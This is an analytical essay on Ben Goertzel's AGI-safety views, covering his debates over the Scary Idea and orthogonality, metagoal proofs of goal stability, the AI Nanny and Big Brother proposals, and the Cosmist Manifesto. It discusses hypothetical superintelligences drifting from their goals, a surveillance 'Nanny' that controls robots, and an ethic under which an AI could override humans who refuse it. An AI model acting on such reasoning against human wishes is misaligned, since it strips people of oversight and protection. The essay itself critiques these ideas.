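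Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. He worried most about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction. They might also rush to build a superhuman AGI that "does bad things of its own volition". This last risk is hard to distinguish from the Scary Idea except in how likely he thought it was. He weighed these risks against the daily deaths from diseases that AGI might cure, and the dangers from nanotechnology and biotechnology that it might help to control.

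### "Nobody is advocating building a random mind"

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses the missing argument. Goertzel described a 2010 class at Rutgers University at which Anna Salamon, a colleague of Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, told students that a superhuman AGI was "almost sure" to destroy humanity unless its makers had an explicit theory of Friendliness. By his account, she gave the argument about random minds when he asked why. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care. She then appealed to "better safe than sorry".

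Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments.

Goertzel's reply defeats the argument from random minds. A better argument is that AGI developers may try to give an AGI human values and fail. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* uses thought experiments from moral philosophy and evidence from psychology to argue that these values are complex and difficult to specify. Goertzel largely agrees. In 2010 he called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and concluded that an AGI would have to learn it by interacting with people. The outcome then depends on the teaching, and in 2002 he had warned that an AI might become superhuman without ever learning to tell whether a human is happy.

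Large language models have weakened this objection. They learn many human concepts from text, and Goertzel argued in 2025 that people's ability to influence the models through training "hints that value learning is tractable". An AGI can therefore probably learn what people mean by happiness, but this does not show that it will keep caring about happiness as it becomes more capable.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can in principle go with any goal. Their example was a superintelligence with the goal of turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel expected a real mind to drift away from such a "stupid" goal because explicit goals would control only part of what it did. Muehlhauser thought the machine was unlikely to change a goal it was already trying to achieve. Goertzel said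 that neither of them had a rigorous argument.

In 2025 he added the argument that mammals are generally both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. But in 2002 he had explained human compassion as a product of evolution, and an engineered AGI would not share that history. In the debate with Shapira, he granted that the thesis was probably true in principle, but called it misleading because people won't choose minds at random. He had also tried to show that an AGI with bad values would become compassionate as it grew more intelligent, but said he hadn't quite managed to yet. If intelligence does not reliably bring compassion, developers have to get the first AGI's values right.

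### Keeping an AGI's values stable

As an alternative to a safety proof, Goertzel proposed in 2010 making early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying their ethics along with their intelligence. Humanity could use the results to decide whether to continue, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" that would guard against dangerous technology. A 2007 essay in DynaPsych similarly argues that an AGI needs to learn ethical judgement in a rich social environment because such judgement depends so much on context.

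The debate with Shapira includes an early example of this approach. OmegaClaw, an agent from Goertzel's group, combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while talking to a user. It sometimes misunderstood what the user wanted, and its rewrites occasionally stopped it from working. The team then had it test changes on a clone first, a simple version of the check that Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to make. But such a test will catch a crash much more easily than a gradual change in values. The team had not yet added a sophisticated goal system, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether compassion would last.

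Goertzel still rejects fixed rules in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), because an AGI could work around them or bribe someone to change them. He proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change. Some aim to keep the main goals stable, and others let them change at a moderate pace.

For stable goals, he uses the contraction mapping theorem. Let x be a probability distribution describing how the AGI behaves over some period, and F(x) the distribution after a round of self-modification. Let d measure the distance between two distributions. Suppose there is a number c below 1 such that, for every x and y,

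d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

Repeated rounds then lead to a single distribution x\* that no longer changes, so F(x\*) = x\*. If c is 0.5, each round at least halves the remaining distance to x\*.

The theorem guarantees that the system settles, but possibly on terrible values. In this simple form, the endpoint does not depend on the starting point, so a kind AGI and a cruel one that followed the same F would end up with the same values. Safety depends on F, the whole process by which the AGI changes itself, and someone would have to show that a real system's F leads to good values. Goertzel says that his proofs are only sketches and that the problem has no full solution that is both general and realistic.

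He also moved closer to Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, the values that humanity would converge on if people were better informed and more reflective. In 2010 he called it "incredibly infeasible", but by 2024 he thought AGIs that refined their values in close collaboration with diverse communities might come fairly near it.

Goertzel told Shapira that his own results were strongest for systems with enormous resources, which might simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had not found a way to prove the same for an AGI barely at the human level. His results are therefore weakest for the period he considers most dangerous, between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence.

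### Openness and the arguments of 2025 and 2026

Goertzel's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book repeats much of the 2010 post. He accepts that nobody can rule out extinction, but sees no good argument for moving from "might" to "almost certainly will". He thinks Yudkowsky's main mistake is treating intelligence as pure optimization, apart from the experience and relationships that shape real minds. He also argues that people can still influence an AGI through its design, its owners and its early uses.

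He also accuses the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out under the post that the book's claim is narrower, covering only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies". Goertzel himself thinks language models lack the architecture for human-level AGI. But OmegaClaw relies on standard language models, so his own approach may still fall under the book's claim.

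His main political proposal is to spread control of AGI widely. He argues that a system with thousands or millions of contributors is less likely to pursue one group's narrow goals, and that openness can make AGI safer, as it often does with other software. He welcomed OpenAI's founding in December 2015, but the company later kept its leading models closed. He told Shapira that he was launching OpenBGI "the way I think OpenAI should have been set up". It will have a for-profit part and a non-profit part, with agreements intended to stop the for-profit part from squashing the other.

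Open code lets more people find faults, but it also gives early AGI to the "nasty humans" Goertzel feared in 2010. He answers that the likely alternative is worse, with Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each using an early AGI for geopolitical ends. That fear is reasonable, but it supports openness only as the less dangerous option.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, found much of the case reasonable, including the claims that developers were not taking enough care and that the risks were real. But he thought that sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism, and he still called the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "extremely incorrect".

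Earlier that year, Shapira had asked Goertzel for his probability of doom, and he answered "π percent", a joke about how little anyone can know. Given an imaginary dial that would speed up or slow down everyone's AI research, he chose to speed it up because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway". That is a poor reason to go faster, given Webmind and the missed date of 2016.

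## The ethics of joy, growth and choice, and the Cosmist Manifesto

Goertzel argued in 2002 that only very abstract values were likely to last in an AI that rewrites itself. In 2004 he proposed three such values, joy, growth and choice, as a guide for AGI and the long-term future. They later became the core values of his *Cosmist Manifesto*. He came to them partly through a disagreement with the Extropians about compassion.

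### The disagreement with the Extropians

In "The Extropian Creed", Goertzel agrees with the Extropians that humanity is not the end point of cosmic evolution and that much of morality depends on biology and culture. He shares their anger at governments that stop people from experimenting on their own minds and bodies. But most Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, and he considers their indifference to people who lose out dangerous.

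Goertzel quotes a 1993 exchange between the roboticist Hans Moravec and the writer Mark Dery. Moravec called the social effects of robots largely irrelevant because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". When Dery objected to comparing failed reptiles with people at the bottom of society, Moravec replied, "But I would." Goertzel grants that Moravec was playing devil's advocate and that Max More, who started the movement, sometimes imagined a benevolent superman.

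His other example is his friend Sasha Chislenko, a programmer who once told him, half joking, that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate. Yet Chislenko gave away his own ideas online and helped younger thinkers for free. Goertzel sees this contradiction as the central weakness of Extropianism. One friend's inconsistency is weak evidence for that, and Goertzel himself warns against generalizing too far from it.

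In the mid-1990s Goertzel had suggested on the Extropians' email list that compassion was an ethical universal. He got some flaming and a few "Ayn Rand-ish refutations", and left when his free 30 days ran out. In 2000 he still had little argument for the claim beyond a feeling that it was true and that societies could not have evolved without compassion. He ended the essay hoping for a "humanist transhumanism".

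### From happiness to Voluntary Joyous Growth

He made a more systematic attempt in February 2004 in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004), where he asks what would make the far future good. A Transcension is any fundamental change that technology brings to life and mind, whether or not it comes as fast as a Singularity. He thinks most moral rules are too closely tied to human society to survive such a change, so he looks for a principle that is very general but still has some content. Reason can show whether a set of rules serves a principle, but in his view the choice of principle is ultimately nonrational.

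He arrives at his own principle in three steps:

1. Maximize happiness. Goertzel calls this Cosmic Hedonism. The trouble is that the best universe might then be one endless wave of bliss, with no thought, life or individuals in it.
2. Maximize happiness and growth, where growth is an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. A constant state of bliss no longer qualifies. But humans are "far from maximally happy", and an AI following this principle would probably replace them with something better. Goertzel says so himself.
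3. Maximize happiness, growth and choice. This is Voluntary Joyous Growth. Beings should be able to choose their own destiny, including unhappiness or stagnation.

Since the three aims can conflict, he says they need weights. He gives no formula, but the simplest version would score each possible future as

S = aJ + bG + cC

where J, G and C are the amounts of joy, growth and choice, and a, b and c are their weights. Written this way, the second step does not quite do its job. A future with no growth at all can still get the highest score if it contains enough joy. To exclude featureless bliss, Goertzel would need to set a minimum for growth, and he doesn't.

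Choice has a similar problem. When two wills conflict, Goertzel sides with "the being whose choice will lead to greater universal happiness and growth". Suppose an AI wants to take the Earth apart and use the material to run a trillion happy, inventive minds, and eight billion people refuse. The AI's plan produces far more happiness and growth, so under this rule the AI prevails, and the people's refusal has no weight in settling the conflict.

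Elsewhere in the essay he says that human choices would be "respected and figured into the equation" even if an AI found a better use for the matter that people are made of. On this reading, people's refusal counts toward C, and they are safe if c is large enough. He doesn't say how large c should be, or whether the choices of minds that don't exist yet would count. The principle therefore gives humans very little definite protection, and the least against an AI much happier and more creative than they are.

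Goertzel considers a stricter version in which choice comes first and joy and growth only settle conflicts. He rejects it because everyone might choose to live alone in video games forever, without happiness or growth. This fits badly with his reason for adding choice, which was to let beings make that sort of decision. The stricter version would not save the people in the example either, because joy and growth would still settle their dispute with the AI.

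In practice, Goertzel wanted to try as hard as possible to let people go on living on Earth as they do now, partly because more of them would then accept the change. But he doubted that anyone could guarantee this. That left three options: lie to people, persuade them that the risk was acceptable, or go ahead against their will. He chose persuasion. People's protection would therefore have to come from being able to refuse the AGI before anyone built it.

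### Humaneness and universal attractors

Yudkowsky's alternative was to base an AI's values on humaneness, meaning the qualities people wish they had, such as compassion and fairness, rather than on all human traits, which include tribalism. Yudkowsky had told Goertzel that a draft of the essay did not do his theory justice, so Goertzel criticized a position he had constructed himself, "Humane AI", which he thought was similar. Under Humane AI, an ethical system is humane to the extent that people would approve of it after careful thought and discussion.

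Goertzel doubts that this is well defined, since the answer may depend on how one combines different people's wishes. He also thinks the majority can be wrong. Most people would probably keep belief in God, which he considers ethically undesirable and doesn't want to pass on to an AGI. Asking what wiser people would want requires a further ethical standard to define "wiser". He also expects such a "complex and messy network of beliefs" to fall apart as an AI rewrites itself.

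The point about wisdom is good, but it also applies to Goertzel. He admits that judging most of humanity wrong may look "bizarrely egomaniacal", and that individual choice, progress and pleasure are especially American values. He responds with the hypothesis that an AGI that starts from Voluntary Joyous Growth is more likely to help people become wiser than one that starts from human nature as it is.

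Goertzel also tries to show that his values are more than a matter of taste. He thinks joy, growth and choice are "universal attractors" that arise in many kinds of complex system. An attractor is a pattern that a changing system tends to reach from many different starting points, just as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom. He thinks an AGI is therefore more likely to keep these values. He argues that the universe grows and that evolution has produced creatures with stronger wills and a greater capacity for joy.

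Goertzel argues that compassion follows from the other three values. Beings that value joy, growth and choice will be good to others because those others can then contribute more. He also gives an evolutionary argument. In a small tribe, each member survives better if the others are alive and healthy, so moderate compassion emerges even among unrelated people. He admits that it is harder to see how compassion would evolve in a large modern society, but he suspects that a society without it would collapse into tribes, where it would evolve again.

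This argument works for beings that need one another. A superintelligent AI might need nothing from people, in which case neither the tribe nor the usefulness of cooperation would give it a reason to be kind. Being an attractor also doesn't make something good. Goertzel grants that a power-hungry "Megalomaniac AI" may be an attractor too, though he thinks few AIs would start close enough to fall into it. He also describes the beauty of a species that recognizes its time is over and ends itself gracefully, but adds that he is being "intentionally outrageous" and would never act against his own species.

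Goertzel kept looking for firmer foundations. In *Universal Ethics* (October 2004), he sought an ethical core that would hold for any type of mind. In *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* (March 2011), he admitted that he had never had a "really crisp philosophical explanation of why these three". His new explanation was that growth turns present possibilities into future facts, while choice turns future possibilities into present facts. This is neat, but it describes how the values relate to time and gives no reason to value them.

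### AI Buddha, AI Big Brother and AI Nanny

The 2004 essay ends with a decision about which kind of AGI to build. "AI Buddha" would follow Voluntary Joyous Growth and improve itself without limit. "AI Big Brother", which Goertzel also calls a Singularity Steward, would keep the human world roughly as it is and stop anyone from developing technology that could destroy it.

Goertzel wanted to build the values into the Buddha's design as well as teach them. For example, Novamente could reward its concept-forming process when a new concept contained a lot of new pattern (growth) or tended to produce positive feelings when the system thought about it (joy). He thought choice was already there because the program consisted of many semi-autonomous agents. This argument is weak because giving a program's parts freedom does not make the program respect people's freedom. He found the Buddha more appealing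 but "even more risky", since nobody knew how goals would hold up through repeated self-modification.

Big Brother would be easier to build because it would not need to improve itself. But it would have to watch everyone, perhaps by scanning brains in real time for dangerous thoughts. Goertzel imagined it altering the brains of rebellious AGI researchers, and he expected some power bloc to build it for its own ends. If those problems could be avoided, he thought life under it might be close to utopian, with cheap food and energy and small city-states of like-minded people. He suggested making it a global brain that drew on everyone's thoughts, an idea related to his World Wide Brain of the 1990s.

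As in his 2010 proposal, experiments with early AIs would come first, then a public discussion of the results. Humanity should then build the Steward if self-improving AGI looks too dangerous, and otherwise build AGI as fast as possible.

By 2011 Goertzel was leaning "gradually and reluctantly" toward a version of the second option. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever more damage, and that people will be less and less able to keep watch. He also considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable. He therefore proposes an AI that would protect humanity for a limited time while people work out how to bring about a good Singularity.

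| | AI Buddha (2004) | AI Big Brother (2004) | AI Nanny (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Spread joy, growth and choice | Keep human life safe and much as it is | Protect people while they plan a good Singularity |
| Self-improvement | Repeated, without limit | Only against an outside threat | No rapid change |
| What ends its rule | Nothing specified | Agreement between it and the vast majority of people | Handover to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
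| Main risk he grants | Danger to humanity | Oppression, or capture by a power bloc | Misreading its own goals |

The Nanny is gentler than Big Brother. Goertzel gives it the goals of abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and a strong inhibition against doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. It should also listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its instructions. But it would control a huge force of robots and a worldwide surveillance system. He calls its intelligence only mildly superhuman, yet puts it as far above ours as ours is above that of apes. This is an odd choice for a system that people are supposed to be able to correct, since apes have very little influence over what humans do.

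He accepts that installing it would take either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without permission. In 2004 he had called Big Brother's politics a serious problem, and a time limit doesn't solve that problem.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more technical objection. According to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel's 2011 article contains a partial answer. The Nanny hardly modifies itself, so its makers avoid the hard problem of showing that its goals would survive a long series of rewrites. They would still have to specify the goals correctly and make sure that the system interpreted them as intended. Goertzel calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and says only that the alternatives may be worse. Muehlhauser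 and Salamon therefore seem to be mostly right.

He also responds to the fear that the Nanny might turn selfish, asking why it would change its goals at all. Yet in his dialogue with Muehlhauser, published a year later, he expected a superintelligence to drift away from a "stupid" goal. Perhaps a system that barely changes itself would drift less, but he needs the Nanny to be stable for 200 years.

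The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also covers a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever. Goertzel had ruled out that option as undesirable in his 2011 article.

### The Cosmist Manifesto

The Manifesto turns these values into a philosophy of life. Goertzel began it in mid-2009 as a few pages of notes, wrote the first entries for its separate blog in several 18-hour days, and expanded them over the following months. He published the finished text as *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) with Humanity+ Press, under a licence that allows free copying. He had chaired the transhumanist organization that the press belonged to and still sat on its board.

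An early draft defined Cosmism partly as living "in a positive way". Goertzel later explained what "positive" meant by adding joy, growth and freedom to the definition. He treats these three values more loosely than he did in 2004. He no longer tells anyone to maximize them, and says it would be folly to try to list all Cosmist values.

He also now describes joy, following the psychologist Paulhan, as the feeling of increasing unity, such as what someone feels on finding a pattern they have been looking for. This answers the problem of featureless bliss better than his 2004 account did, because if joy requires an increase in unity, a universe where nothing changes can't be joyful for long. But he points out that joy and growth could exist without individuals, and that only choice requires them. Individual people therefore matter to Cosmism mainly because they can choose.

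Goertzel also explains compassion in terms of shared patterns and joy. If Jim and Bob have each lost a wife, the same pattern exists in both men, and some joy arises when the two instances connect. He doesn't want unlimited compassion, because a mind completely open to everyone else's feelings would stop being a separate mind.

### Russian Cosmism, Turchin and Prisco

Goertzel draws little on the Russian Cosmists. He chose the name Cosmism "for lack of a better one" and largely ignores how earlier writers used it. His short history of the term relies on Wikipedia for its account of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who believed that settling space would bring humanity perfection and immortality and that even atoms were in some sense alive. It does not mention Nikolai Fyodorov, the Russian Cosmist who wanted science to raise the dead, although Goertzel's own list of convictions includes a version of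 that idea. He traces the book's basic theme to reading science fiction and the life of the Buddha between the ages of six and nine.

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American computer scientist, was a more direct influence. Goertzel dedicated the book to him after Turchin died in 2010. Around 2000, they worked together in New Jersey, trying to sell software based on Turchin's method for making programs more efficient, and talked about immortality, AI and the philosophy of mathematics. Turchin also helped originate the global brain idea. Goertzel says he never explicitly discussed Cosmism with Turchin, though he has rarely met anyone "more Cosmist in their attitudes".

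The Ten Cosmist Convictions near the start of the book are mostly by Giulio Prisco, who posted a first version to the Order of Cosmic Engineers mailing list. Goertzel edited and slightly extended it. The convictions are that humans will merge with technology, create sentient AI, move their minds into computers, spread to the stars and eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". Prisco explained that "will" expresses an intention, not an inevitability. The list contains no evidence that any of these things is possible.

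### Panpsychism, uploading and the future of humans

Goertzel is a panpsychist: he thinks everything has some form of awareness. *Some Cosmist Principles* (Goertzel, 2010), a list that IEET published in January, states this without qualification, while the book adds "or at least 'proto-awareness'". On this view, a person differs from a rock in having far more complex patterns, and human reflective consciousness is one special form of an awareness that exists everywhere. So an AGI would also be aware in some way, and the question would be what its awareness was like.

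Goertzel claims that panpsychism is the only view of awareness free of complex contradictions, and that it is obvious to people in the right state of mind. He doesn't explain how countless tiny awarenesses would combine into one person's experience, which is the standard objection to panpsychism. Panpsychism also makes his ethics harder to apply, because if everything is slightly sentient, someone has to decide whose choices count and how much.

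He is similarly confident about uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer or robot. Goertzel thinks a mind is a set of patterns, so an uploaded Bob Jones would be the same person as the original, just as Bob at 4:15 is the same person as Bob at 4:14. Replacing the brain one neuron at a time would help Bob feel continuous with his old self. Reconstructing him from his writings and videos would be inferior, because the copy might not feel like a continuation. Goertzel also worries that a human mind without a human body might soon stop being human. He says a mind that improves too quickly would experience the change as one mind dying and another being born.

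Goertzel is both enthusiastic and careful about AGI. "Transhuman AGI? Bring it on!" he writes, provided that its makers design it with proper values. Later he says that people need much more study before they know whether building a "god" is the best thing to do. He also asks "Do we need an AI babysitter?", a question he took up a year later as the AI Nanny.

In one chapter, Goertzel argues that Cosmism doesn't advocate human extinction, because abolishing people by force would violate the principle of choice. Anyone may stay human, as long as they don't reduce the joy, growth and choice of others. But he says a Cosmist would obviously choose a joyful, free world without humans over a static, fascist one run by them.

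He considers this dilemma very unlikely, since humans won't be powerful enough to get in the way of the minds that come after them. This is little comfort, because the same weakness would leave humans unable to defend themselves if those minds wanted what they had. He admits that any guarantee of human well-being after the Singularity would be "bloody hard to come by".

### Reception

The Manifesto's first supporters were people close to Goertzel. He says encouragement from Prisco and the futurist Samantha Atkins led directly to the book, and he quotes both in it. He hoped readers might form a loose confederation, and named the Order of Cosmic Engineers and the Turing Church, another small futurist group, as close examples. He predicted that there would never be "a Cosmist Church of any size or influence".

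Goertzel's father, who often attended Unitarian services, noticed strong similarities between Cosmism and Unitarianism, a liberal and mostly creedless religion. Goertzel agreed that Cosmism was close to a combination of Unitarianism and transhumanism. He thought it could offer some of what religion does, such as a sense of connection to something larger, without the supernatural beliefs. However, the book is not strictly scientific, as he puts the odds that psychic powers are real at 90 to 10.

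Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres are much more hostile. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they count modern cosmism among seven overlapping ideologies that they hold responsible for much of the drive to build AGI. The others are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that nobody can properly test an AGI for safety because it has no defined task.

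Goertzel's career supports the claim that the movements overlap. He has been both research director of the Singularity Institute and chairman of Humanity+, and in the Manifesto he leaves the differences between these groups to "future sociologists with too much time on their hands". The link to eugenics is harder to judge. In 2004 he wrote that the only real hope for improving human nature was to modify the genome or the brain. But he opposes forcing such changes on anyone, and in 2000 he condemned Moravec for treating some people as worse failures than others. Critics have a stronger case against his rule for conflicts of will, because it lets happier and more creative minds overrule people who have refused.
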